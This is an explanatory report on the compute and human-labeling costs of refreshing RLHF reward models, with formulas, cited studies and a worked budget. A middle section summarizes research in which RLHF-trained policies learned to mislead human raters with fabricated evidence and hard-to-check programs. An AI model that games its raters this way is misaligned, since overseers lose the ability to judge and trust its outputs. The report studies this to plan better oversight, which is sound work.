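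For judges, the FLOP column understates the difference, because a judge writes its reasoning one token at a time, as the policy writes the story. The midpoints of the step times in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* add up to about 60 seconds. If a judge the size of the policy wrote as many tokens as the policy, it would add another 37 seconds, making the step about 60% longer.

The extra time may be worthwhile. *G-Core* (2025), which describes a training system for RLHF, cites evidence that reasoning before scoring improves both the accuracy of the reward and the final policy. A judge that follows written instructions also needs no retraining when the developer changes the criteria. The developer is therefore choosing between retraining once and using more compute on every rollout. In the example, a judge that scores each story alone needs 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP more than a scalar model per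 100,000 rollouts, an increase of 1.5 times the scalar model's compute. That increase is almost six times the compute needed to retrain the scalar model on 4,400 pairs.

Mixture-of-experts judges need less compute than their size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The judge Baldo and colleagues ran on every rollout has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. By the counting rule, it could read a story and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning with slightly less compute than the 8-billion-parameter scalar model needs. However, it would occupy about 70 GB of memory, and generating the reasoning would still be slow.

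If a judge compares each rollout with a reference response, the developer may also have to replace the references as the policy improves. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the rollout being the better of the two. If the reference stories come from the starting policy, an improved policy may win nearly every comparison. Its 16 stories for a prompt might all score between 0.97 and 0.99, which leaves little to learn from. Generating new reference stories takes no human labels, but it changes the meaning of the scores, just as a new reward model does.

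### Scoring while the policy writes

Most RLHF systems run generation, scoring and updating one after another on the same GPUs, according to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026). Yan and colleagues instead sent each story to the reward model in pieces, so that it could process one piece while the policy generated the next. The reward model scored the story once the last piece arrived. This did not change the stories or the training updates. The time to reach a given reward fell from 4,200 to 3,500 minutes with the 7-billion-parameter policy, and from 13,000 to 10,000 minutes with a 3-billion-parameter one.

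Overlapping scoring with generation reduces GPU idle time but doesn't reduce FLOPs. It can save at most the time spent scoring, and it can slow generation if both models compete for the same GPU. Pieces of about 500 tokens worked best. With 100-token pieces, the GPUs lost time switching between models, and with pieces of 1,000 tokens or more, less of the scoring overlapped with generation.

A judge benefits less from overlap within a single story because it can read early pieces in advance but can't properly begin its reasoning until the story has an ending. But it can judge the short stories in a batch while the policy finishes the long ones. This works best if the judge has its own GPUs. Yan and colleagues gave one GPU in eight to the reward model, so the developer paid for that eighth of the hardware no matter how little time scoring took.

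They saved more by reducing the wait for long responses. They started a few extra stories in each batch, trained the policy on the first ones to finish, and completed the rest in later batches. This alone cut the 7-billion-parameter run to 2,700 minutes, and combining both methods cut it to about 2,300. Some responses then came from a slightly older policy, but 99% finished with a delay of at most one step. Longer delays are riskier. In a test that let training fall five steps behind, the policy learned more slowly and ended up worse. Baldo and colleagues discarded rollouts more than eight steps old, which wastes the compute used to generate them.

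If the developer refreshes the reward model during an asynchronous run, some finished stories may still be waiting for scores. Scores from two reward models aren't comparable, so the developer should have the same reward model score every story in a group, even if that means scoring some of them twice.

### Waiting, validating and retuning

GPUs may be idle while people label. The larger reasoning run in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 76 hours and 1,223 GPU-hours, which corresponds to 16 GPUs. Reserving those GPUs through a one-week wait for labels would use 2,688 GPU-hours, more than twice what the training used. A developer can avoid this by renting GPUs by the hour or running other jobs. Continuing to train the policy also uses the GPUs, but makes the labels less current.

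Retraining takes much more memory than scoring. Training also needs space for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, typically bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. For 8 billion parameters, that is 128 GB, so a GPU that comfortably runs the reward model often can't retrain it. The developer also needs to keep the old reward model available, to compare it with the new one on the same stories and to return to it if the new one fails.

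Validating a reward model can take more compute than retraining it. Scoring 1,000 held-out pairs takes only about 0.3% as much compute as the example policy run, but training a trial policy, which is the more reliable test, takes far more. A trial with 10,000 rollouts would use more than twice as much compute as retraining on 4,400 pairs. Testing three candidate reward models this way would use 30% of the compute of a full policy run at each refresh, not counting the work of comparing the resulting stories.

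A new reward model may also need new training settings. If its scores spread twice as widely as the old model's, the same KL coefficient β restrains the policy half as much relative to the reward. Fixed deductions, such as the λ that Baldo and colleagues used for penalties, also have half the relative effect. The developer can reduce this problem by rescaling each reward model's scores to the same average and spread on a fixed set of stories. That set should include recent outputs, since a scale that works for plain stories may not work for the ones the policy now writes.

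Little has been published on how much compute such retuning takes. The nearest figure comes from *CantoneseLLM v2*, where failed attempts at reinforcement learning used 775 GPU-hours, or 46% on top of the 1,697 used by the successful runs. However, those runs used no learned reward model, and the failures didn't follow a refresh. A developer with no records from its own refreshes can reasonably add about half to the estimated policy compute for the first one. Later refreshes may need a smaller allowance if the model sizes, score scale and training code stay the same.

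## How costs change when policies get stronger and outputs harder to judge

As policies improve, each judgment may take longer and require raters who are harder to find. Raters may also agree less, so the developer needs more judgments to learn the same thing. A stronger policy may also find the reward model's errors sooner, so the model would need refreshing more often. These effects multiply, so if comparisons take twice as long, rater accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the refresh interval halves, the labeling bill grows about ninefold. There is good evidence that difficult work takes a long time to judge, mixed evidence that raters agree less on it, and almost no evidence on how policy strength affects the refresh interval.

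### Longer judgments and scarcer raters

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations and work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Experts scored it by comparing unlabeled work from a model and a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages.

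Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361, so four first-time comparisons cost nearly as much as one new answer from an expert. RLHF relies partly on comparing answers being much easier than writing them, and that advantage is smaller here. For work like this, a developer should also price expert-written examples for supervised fine-tuning before ordering a large batch of comparisons.

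Patwardhan and colleagues warn that median wages probably understate what such experts cost. At the illustrative rate of $120 an hour, with 80% of labels kept, each usable 109-minute comparison costs about $270. A refresh with 4,400 of them would cost about $1.2 million, compared with the $330,000 estimated earlier for 30-minute comparisons. The experts are also hard to find. OpenAI required at least four years of experience, an interview, a background check and a quiz, and it chose fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks for the benchmark.

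Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, report similar demands for 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. Six frontier models answered each question, with responses averaging about 7,500 words, and two experts judged every response. Each expert spent about five hours per question ranking the six responses, scoring them on five qualities and checking them against a list of requirements. The judging took more than 4,000 hours in total.

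Ranking several responses together makes better use of an expert's reading time than judging separate pairs. A ranking of six orders 15 pairs, or one pair per 20 minutes, and the expert reads each response once instead of five times. The 15 results overlap, though, because knowing that A beats B and B beats C also settles A against C. A ranking of six has 720 possible outcomes, so it contains at most 9.5 bits of information, while 15 separate choices could contain 15.

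Arnal and colleagues note that adding newer models to their benchmark becomes harder as they lose access to the original experts. A developer who refreshes a reward model every few weeks has the same problem, and a replacement expert may have different standards.

Both studies show that difficult tasks take a long time to judge, but not that a better answer to the same task takes longer to judge than a worse one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring this. Its raters spent an average of 540 seconds checking a program from a policy before RLHF and 558 seconds checking one from afterwards. That is an increase of only 3%, but a ten-minute limit left little room for a larger one. Judging time may therefore grow mainly because developers give stronger policies harder tasks, and a developer who keeps asking for the same short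 stories might see little change.

### The price of noise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the more detailed of two stories tends to be better. Let q be the share of pairs in which it really is better, and let p be the probability that a rater picks the better story. Raters will then pick the detailed story in a share

$$q_{\text{obs}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + (2p-1)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

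The distance from an even split shrinks by 2p − 1, the factor used earlier to compare annotators. With n labels, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n). For the distance to equal z standard errors, the developer needs

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{4\,(2p-1)^2\,(q-\frac12)^2}$$

The table uses q = 0.6 and z = 2, for which n is 100/(2p − 1)².

| Rater accuracy p | Labels needed | Cost at $2.50 | Cost at $75 |
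|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | $250 | $7,500 |
| 80% | 278 | $690 | $21,000 |
| 70% | 625 | $1,600 | $47,000 |
| 60% | 2,500 | $6,300 | $188,000 |
| 55% | 10,000 | $25,000 | $750,000 |

When labelers' accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, determining a preference costs nine times as much, and a further fall to 55% quadruples that cost. Training a reward model amounts to estimating many preferences together, so its labeling cost rises by roughly the same factors.

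A developer usually can't observe p, because nobody knows for certain which story is better. But two raters with independent errors agree with probability A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

$$2A - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to 1/(2A − 1), and the developer can measure A by having two people judge the same pairs. The formula also works for rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When there are no ties, τ equals 2A − 1. The last column of the table below gives the number of labels that provide as much information as one error-free label.

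| Judgments | Agreement between two people | Implied accuracy | Labels per error-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | 73–77% | 84–87% | 1.9–2.2 |
| Chat, Anthropic's workers and researchers | 63% | 75% | 3.8 |
| Professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues | 70.8% | 82% | 2.4 |
| Executive decisions, Arnal and colleagues | 67% | 79% | 2.9 |

Experts who spent hours on long documents agreed about as often as ordinary raters did on short texts, so labels for harder work aren't necessarily noisier. Converting agreement to accuracy is rough, though, because raters who share a bias agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and raters with different tastes may disagree without either being wrong. The GDPval figure also includes partial credit for cases where one expert calls a tie and the other doesn't.

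The clearest evidence that a model's strength affects agreement comes from GDPval, where experts always compared a model's work with a professional's. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work experts could more easily tell apart from the professional's. Choices are harder when the two responses are closer in quality, so agreement might rise again if models became much better than professionals.

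In a refresh, both stories in a comparison often come from the same policy. Raters struggle to choose between two equally good stories from a strong policy, just as they do between two equally bad ones from a weak policy. A developer who sees rater agreement falling should therefore first check whether the policy's stories have become too similar. Pairing them with stories from an earlier version of the policy may restore some of the difference without raising the cost per label.

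### Errors in the same direction

The noise formula assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose instead that raters skim, and that they pick the detailed story in 60% of pairs when careful reading would favor it in only 50%. The typical error in the estimated share is then

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + \frac{1}{4n}}$$

At $2.50 per label, going from 400 labels to 40,000 raises the cost from $1,000 to $100,000 but lowers the error only from 10.3 to 10.0 percentage points. More labels reduce only the second term, so they cannot bring the error below 10 points.

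*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) gives an extreme example of errors in one direction. It compared AI graders' marks on 56 student projects with teaching assistants' marks, on a 100-point scale. GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48.1 points lower on average, and its mean absolute error was also 48.1, so essentially all its marks were below the teaching assistants'. Differences in the grading conditions may explain part of that gap, but grading more projects wouldn't close it.

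Harshness applied equally to every project cancels out when two projects are compared. Biases are dangerous when they depend on a feature of the response, such as detail, because a policy can learn to produce that feature. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a policy to exploit its human raters in this way.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. In the second task, the policy wrote programs. The reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in a longer set, because a pilot showed that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

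The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the raters were wrong.

| Task and reward | Rater error before RLHF | Rater error after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
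|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The trained policies produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote.

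For programs, the noise formula implies that the fall in accuracy from 68.7% to 54.3% would multiply the number of labels needed by 19. This estimate is optimistic because many of the new errors were in the same direction, with raters approving wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, raters were right only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. More labels like these would make a refreshed reward model more confident in the wrong answers.

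The raters judged single outputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to comparisons. They were also under time pressure, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts or more time would have helped. In a control experiment, policies trained on true correctness misled raters far less when they were wrong, so the flawed rewards were probably responsible. Where reference answers exist, including them in the reward is a better use of money than buying more hurried judgments.

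A cheap automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations can identify faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on programs from the policies trained with ordinary RLHF.

The later studies of professional work gave experts much more time but had no answer key like the ones for these questions and programs, so they measured whether experts agreed. Experts can also agree because the same persuasive argument misled them, so high agreement after a refresh doesn't prove that the labels are right. A developer can add a few dozen responses with known errors to each batch and measure how often raters accept them. Some of these responses should come from the current policy, because errors that people insert by hand may be easier to spot than those that survive training.

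### Whether stronger policies need more frequent refreshes

A stronger policy might find flaws in the reward model with fewer updates. But it might also be better at writing stories people like, and so gain less from exploiting those flaws. In the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Wen and colleagues showed that even small models can mislead raters, but they used only one model size for each task, so their results can't show whether a larger policy would have done so sooner.

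No published experiment appears to directly measure how the number of labels needed changes with policy strength. Asghari and colleagues measured performance against the number of labels for only one policy size, and their simulated rater never needed more time for a difficult pair. A direct test would require training policies of several strengths on the same tasks, having people label their outputs, and counting the labels each policy needs for the same improvement. It would be expensive because every policy would need human labels.

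A developer can learn something similar by recording three numbers at each of its own refreshes. The minutes per comparison show how the price of a label is changing. Agreement between raters shows how many labels it takes to get the same amount of information, and having a second person judge 220 of 4,400 pairs measures agreement to within about three percentage points. The outgoing reward model's accuracy on the new labels shows whether the refresh interval has become too long. The developer should calculate all three separately for each type of task, or a shift toward harder requests will look like an effect of the stronger policy.

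### A limit on savings from a weaker judge

Expensive expert labels make an AI judge more attractive, but the judge may be no better at the task than the policy it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many expert labels such a judge can save. In their setup, each answer has a true score of 0 or 1, and the developer wants to estimate the policy's average score, such as the share of its answers that are correct. The developer buys true scores for a random sample of answers and has the judge score any number of answers as 0 or 1.

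Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. The best unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average whatever the judge's errors, is as precise as multiplying the number of true scores by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the policy is correct. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of true scores needed, even if its own scores are free and unlimited.

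High agreement with the truth isn't enough to make a judge useful. Suppose a policy answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 80% of the time but provides no information. A judge that rejects all 200 wrong answers and 200 correct ones also agrees 80% of the time. Every answer it accepts is correct, but an answer it rejects is equally likely to be right or wrong. Its ρ² is 0.375, and its scores are worth a 60% increase in the number of true scores. Both judges make as many mistakes as the policy, which makes it hard for the developer to count the policy's failures.

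The limit applies when judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is easier, the judge may make fewer mistakes than the policy, and the limit rises. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit is a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for judges that report probabilities, but only for one family of estimates, prediction-powered inference.

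In experiments on exam questions and chat, adding the judge's 0-or-1 scores helped less than doubling the number of true scores would have, unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. The gain was often far smaller.

The condition often fails when comparing policies, because a policy's score is then its win rate. If a new policy beats the old one 52% of the time, a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time exceeds that score. The limit of two no longer applies, but the formula with ρ still does. When the win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the judge's rate of agreement with people. The gain then exceeds a factor of two only if a is above 85%.

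GDPval's automatic grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. By this formula, and ignoring ties, using it would reduce the number of expert comparisons needed for a win rate by only about 10%. Two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and a grader that matched that rate would reduce the number by about 17%. The grader also agreed with experts less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, which could reflect a bias toward output like its own or the greater difficulty of judging good work.

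The theorem is about evaluation, so it applies directly to the human win rates and audits that guide a refresh. It does not limit how many human labels a judge can save in training a reward model, where it is useful only as an analogy. As with the AI labels discussed earlier, that saving depends mainly on whether the judge's mistakes are random.

The same limit applies to human annotators. If general annotators are less accurate at judging legal advice than the policy is at writing it, adding their judgments can at best halve the number of expert judgments needed to measure the policy's accuracy.

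One way around the limit is to accept a small bias in return for a steadier estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the policy's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, but restrict those error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible, so that a small human sample can't produce an absurd estimate. If people found 30 failures and the judge caught 24 of them, the method would restrict the judge's true detection rate to between roughly 70% and 86%.

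The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that also grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, equivalent to adding as much as 43% more human labels. The gains were largest when human labels were few. The method is therefore most useful for expensive expert audits, but even its best result doesn't change the scale of the labeling budget.

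### Helping people judge difficult work

A developer can also try to make each human judgment more accurate. Better accuracy can justify a much higher price. If c is the price of an ordinary label and p the rater's accuracy, and c_a and p_a are the same quantities with assistance, then for random errors assistance pays if

$$\frac{c_a}{c} < \left(\frac{2p_a-1}{2p-1}\right)^2$$

If an expert is right 65% of the time alone and 75% with help, the assisted label is worth 2.8 times as much. If an unassisted label costs $75, the developer could pay up to $208 for an assisted one.

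The simplest form of assistance is to break a judgment into smaller questions. On a benchmark of professional tasks with yes-or-no criteria, *MKA* (2026) found that human raters gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Both figures are far higher than the agreement rates for overall preferences in GDPval, but the tasks and questions differ.

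Arnal and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because the same experts judged the same responses in several ways. Agreement between experts (τ) was 0.34 for overall rankings and 0.43 for rankings based on a checklist for each question. By the noise formula, the checklist would reduce the labels needed by about 21%.

However, raters agree more partly because they are answering a narrower question. For the same expert, τ between the checklist order and the overall ranking was 0.67, so the two ordered about one pair in six differently. In our example, raters might agree almost perfectly on whether a story has a beginning, a conflict and an ending, but disagree about whether it is good.

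Someone also has to choose the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, a 2026 benchmark of business cases, experts wrote their own rubrics for the same cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' rubrics differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. A shared rubric removes this disagreement from the labels, but if it omits something important, such as plot, every label will contain the same error. It makes sense to keep asking labelers for some overall preferences and to have several experts review the rubric, since the cost of the review is spread over all the labels.

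Language models can help people judge outputs by writing critiques that point out possible faults, generating tests for programs, or debating each other while a person decides which is right. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Their own results suggest that models could help most by writing tests people wouldn't think of, because the trained policy's wrong programs often passed the simple tests that people wrote.

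AI assistance can also make raters less independent. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior software engineering, had a second engineer repeat the labeling on five tasks. The two engineers agreed on 85% of criteria, and the AI graders agreed with the first engineer about as often. But whenever the AI graders were unanimous, both engineers saw their verdict before labeling, so some of the agreement may come from engineers accepting the same suggestion. The AI graders differed from one another much more when choosing the better of two attempts than when judging individual criteria. Gemini 4 Argon matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, as often as the second engineer did, while GPT-6 Astra matched on 9.

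Assistance can raise raters' accuracy and still cause harm. Suppose raters working alone are right 70% of the time, and the developer gives them critiques that are correct 85% of the time. With a correct critique, raters are right 90% of the time, but with a wrong one, only 30%. Overall accuracy rises to 81%, which by the noise formula makes one assisted label equivalent to 2.4 unassisted ones. But more than half of the remaining errors now occur where the critique was wrong. If the critic and the policy share blind spots, these errors will often involve the same faults the policy has learned to produce.

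Before using critiques in a refresh, a developer should test their effect on pairs where the better response is known. Half the raters should work alone and half with critiques, and the developer should compare the two groups' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect critiques. During the refresh, raters can record a choice before they see the critique and then revise it. This takes slightly longer, but it lets the developer measure how often critiques change raters' choices and preserves a set of independent judgments.

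## A worked budget for eight refreshes

This example budgets for eight refreshes of a reward model, each with 20,000 new comparisons. Version A trains a small model to write short stories, which general annotators judge. Version B trains a much larger model to produce long professional documents, which experts judge. With the inputs below, version A costs $400,000 for labels and about $3,600 for compute, while version B costs $12 million for labels and about $451,000 for compute.

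| Input | Version A | Version B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshes | 8 | 8 | Assumption |
| New comparisons per refresh | 20,000 | 20,000 | Assumption, within the range of published programs |
| Active parameters in each model | 8 billion | 50 billion | Assumption |
| Tokens per response | 1,000 | 20,000 | Assumption |
| Rollouts per policy run | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | Assumption, equal to 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts |
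| FLOP per parameter per token | 12 | 12 | Standard approximation for generating, scoring and training |
| Useful FLOP per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | Assumption, about 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100 |
| Price per usable human label | $2.50 | $75 | Illustrative prices used above |
| Price per AI label | $0.03 | $0.18 | Illustrative token prices used above |
| Price per accelerator-hour | $4 | $4 | Chosen from the market prices below |

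The expert price of $75 per comparison covers 30 minutes of work. Two 20,000-token outputs contain about 30,000 words, which take more than two hours to read. The price is therefore plausible only if most of each output is reasoning that the expert can skip. If the expert reads everything, the reading time alone costs about $310.

### What an accelerator-hour costs

Rental prices for an H100 GPU vary more than fourfold. In mid-October 2026, the hourly price was $2.74 in an index of transactions at specialized GPU clouds, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated the same month, lists on-demand hourly prices per GPU, on eight-GPU machines, of $3.99 at Lambda, $6.88 at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and $12.29 at Microsoft Azure.

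For newer chips, the table combines market estimates from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the cloud provider Nebius's rates reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026), and US reservation rates from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

| Chip | Market estimate, November 28 | Nebius, from October 1 | AWS reservation, August |
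|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 | $5.19 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 | $5.97–6.87 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 | $12.36 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 | $14.04 |

The AWS column is out of date because AWS raised its reservation prices by about 15% in October, according to the German article *Amazon-Aktie* (2026).

The budget assumes $4 an hour for an H100, close to Lambda's price. Version B might need the H200, which has more memory but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. With H200s at $6.88 an hour, Version B's compute would cost $775,000. A B200 costs 3.2 times as much as an H100 by the market estimate but 1.9 times as much at Nebius. It saves money only if it speeds up the work by more than that ratio, so which chip is cheaper for the job can depend on the seller.

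Prices can also change during the program, since eight refreshes take about nine months at Meta's pace of one release every five weeks. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices had risen 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200 since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. GPUs may be unavailable even at the listed price. Amazon's chief executive said in October that AWS capacity was largely sold out through 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). A developer who needs dozens of GPUs should therefore get a quote with dates before finalizing the budget.

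### Calculating the two bills

With equal model sizes, training the reward model on one pair costs the same as one rollout in a policy run. In version A, the cost is

$$12 \times (8\times 10^{9}) \times 1{,}000 = 9.6\times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which takes 0.24 seconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. In version B it is

$$12 \times (50\times 10^{9}) \times 20{,}000 = 1.2\times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

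or 30 seconds. Retraining the reward model on all labels at every refresh means processing 36 batches of 20,000, or 720,000 pairs. Restarting the policy each time takes 8 × 1.6 million = 12.8 million rollouts.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the reward model | 48 hours, $190 | 6,000 hours, $24,000 |
| Eight policy runs | 853 hours, $3,400 | 106,667 hours, $427,000 |
| 160,000 human labels | $400,000 | $12,000,000 |
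| Total | $404,000 | $12,451,000 |

Generating the pairs for people to label would add less than half a percent to the accelerator hours, so the table leaves it out.

Compute makes up 0.9% of the total in version A and 3.6% in version B. Finding enough experts may be harder than finding the money to pay them. If 80% of comparisons pass quality control, 160,000 usable labels require 200,000 comparisons and 100,000 hours of expert work. To finish each batch in a week, the developer would need more than 300 experts working full time.

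### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. The totals include the training compute shown next to them.

| Change | A: total | A: training compute | B: total | B: training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $404,000 | $3,600 | $12.5 million | $451,000 |
| AI labels 90% of pairs, with an audit | $58,000 | $3,600 | $2.0 million | $451,000 |
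| Selection cuts labels tenfold | $46,000 | $3,400 | $1.7 million | $429,000 |
| Selection saves no labels | $431,000 | $3,600 | $13.0 million | $451,000 |
| Four refreshes, 80,000 labels in all | $202,000 | $1,800 | $6.2 million | $220,000 |
| Four refreshes, still 160,000 labels | $402,000 | $1,800 | $12.2 million | $227,000 |
| Policy continues instead of restarting | $401,000 | $600 | $12.1 million | $77,000 |
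| Rater accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | $3.6 million | $5,100 | $109 million | $643,000 |
| Experts read both outputs in full | unchanged | unchanged | $50.5 million | $451,000 |
| H100s cost $12.29 an hour | $411,000 | $11,000 | $13.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Policy runs are 28 times slower | $495,000 | $95,000 | $23.9 million | $11.9 million |

Rater accuracy has the largest effect. By the noise formula, if accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the developer needs nine times as many labels. Nobody would realistically buy the 1.44 million expert labels in version B, so the developer would do better to give the experts more time or assistance. If that restored their accuracy to 0.8, the developer could justify paying up to $675 per label instead of $75. These calculations assume that the errors are random.

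The row for AI labels counts each one as equal to a human label. If the judge's errors were random but eight AI labels were needed to replace one human label, the additional labels, generation and retraining would cost about $31,000 in version A and $350,000 in version B, and most of the saving would remain. The row also includes an audit of 500 pairs per refresh to detect one-sided errors.

The tenfold saving from selection is probably too optimistic for this program. Asghari and colleagues measured it against offline training, but this program already collects its labels on recent policies. If one selected label replaces only 1.3 random ones, version B would need about 37,000 fewer labels, saving $2.8 million. Generating and scoring 16 long outputs per prompt would offset about $420,000 of that saving at the token prices used above. A developer that runs the policy on its own accelerators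 could pay much less for this step.

The two rows with four refreshes show that most of the budget goes to labels. Halving the number of refreshes saves almost half the budget if the developer also buys half as many labels, but less than 2% in either version if the developer buys the same 160,000 labels in larger batches. Sixteen refreshes with 10,000 labels each would add only about $3,600 to version A and $448,000 to version B, before the cost of additional tests. A developer with a fixed number of labels can refresh more often at little extra cost, if vendors can deliver the smaller batches and each batch is large enough to change the reward model.

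Continuing the policy spreads 1.6 million rollouts across all eight refreshes. In version B, this saves $373,000, or 3% of the total. That saving is too small to justify the risk of carrying damage from one round to the next, so restarting is the better choice in the original budget.

The useful speed of an accelerator is the most uncertain compute input. The step times in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* imply about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per GPU if the reward model is as large as the policy, which is 1/28 of the speed assumed here. The guide's example generates only two short responses per GPU at a time, and a larger batch should be more efficient. But the training run by Yan and colleagues was even slower. If version A's policy runs were equally inefficient, they would take about 122,000 GPU-hours and cost $488,000, more than the labels. This input needs a much wider range than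 the rental price until the developer has timed some real training steps.

### The label price at which compute overtakes labeling

Let N be the number of parameters in each model, L the tokens per response, F the useful FLOP per second, h the price of an accelerator-hour, M the rollouts per policy run, n the new labels per refresh and K the number of refreshes. Dividing the compute bill by the number of labels gives the price at which labels and compute cost the same:

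$$c^* = \frac{h}{3600}\cdot\frac{12NL}{F}\left(\frac{M}{n} + \frac{K+1}{2}\right)$$

In both versions, M/n is 80 and (K + 1)/2 is 4.5, so the compute per label equals that of 84.5 rollouts. That is 20 seconds of accelerator time in version A and 42 minutes in version B. At $4 an hour, the crossover prices are 2.3 cents per label in version A and $2.82 in version B.

In version B, each comparison takes 30 minutes of an expert's time and 42 minutes of accelerator time. Labeling still costs far more than compute because an expert costs $120 an hour and an accelerator costs $4.

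| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | $2.50 | $75 |
| AI label | $0.03 | $0.18 |
| Crossover price | $0.023 | $2.82 |
| Crossover if the policy continues | $0.004 | $0.48 |
| Crossover if policy runs are 28 times slower | $0.60 | $75 |

If AI supplied every label, labels would still cost slightly more than compute in version A, while compute would cost 15 times as much as labels in version B. If people label some of the pairs, compute costs more than labeling in version B when their share is below about 3.5%, or about 1% if the developer also pays for the audit. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, people labeled 6 to 7% of the pairs, which is above both thresholds. So even a program that uses mostly AI labels can spend more on people than on accelerators, unless its accelerators run well below the assumed speed.

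The crossover also changes which savings matter. Continuing the policy saves 3% of version B's original budget, but 19% of the smaller budget once AI labels 90% of the pairs. A developer should therefore recalculate the whole table after each major decision, because a saving that was minor in the original budget may be a large share of the new one.

### Mistakes in planning the budget

A budget that includes reward model training but omits the repeated policy runs leaves out 95% of the compute in both versions. Those runs cost $3,400 in version A and $427,000 in version B. They are easy to overlook because a refresh seems to consist of retraining the reward model.

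Leaving the tests out of the budget can cause a larger underestimate. With AI labels for 90% of the pairs, auditing 500 pairs per refresh costs $10,000 in version A and $300,000 in version B. In version B, that is several times the price of the AI labels. Human labels on the remaining 10% of pairs could also serve as the audit at no extra cost if the developer chose those pairs at random and had the AI judge label them too. This doesn't work if the developer sends people only the most difficult pairs. Comparing each new policy with its predecessor requires more labels, which add $8,000 to version A and $240,000 to version B at 400 comparisons per refresh.

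The table's savings from selection and AI labeling may also overlap, so multiplying them could underestimate the number of human labels needed. The pairs most useful for training a reward model are often the ones an AI judge is likely to get wrong, so people may have to label a larger share of them. No experiment described above tested the two savings together. If selection reduced the number of labels tenfold and AI supplied 90% of the rest, version B would need only 1,600 human labels, or 200 per refresh, which is fewer than its audit requires.

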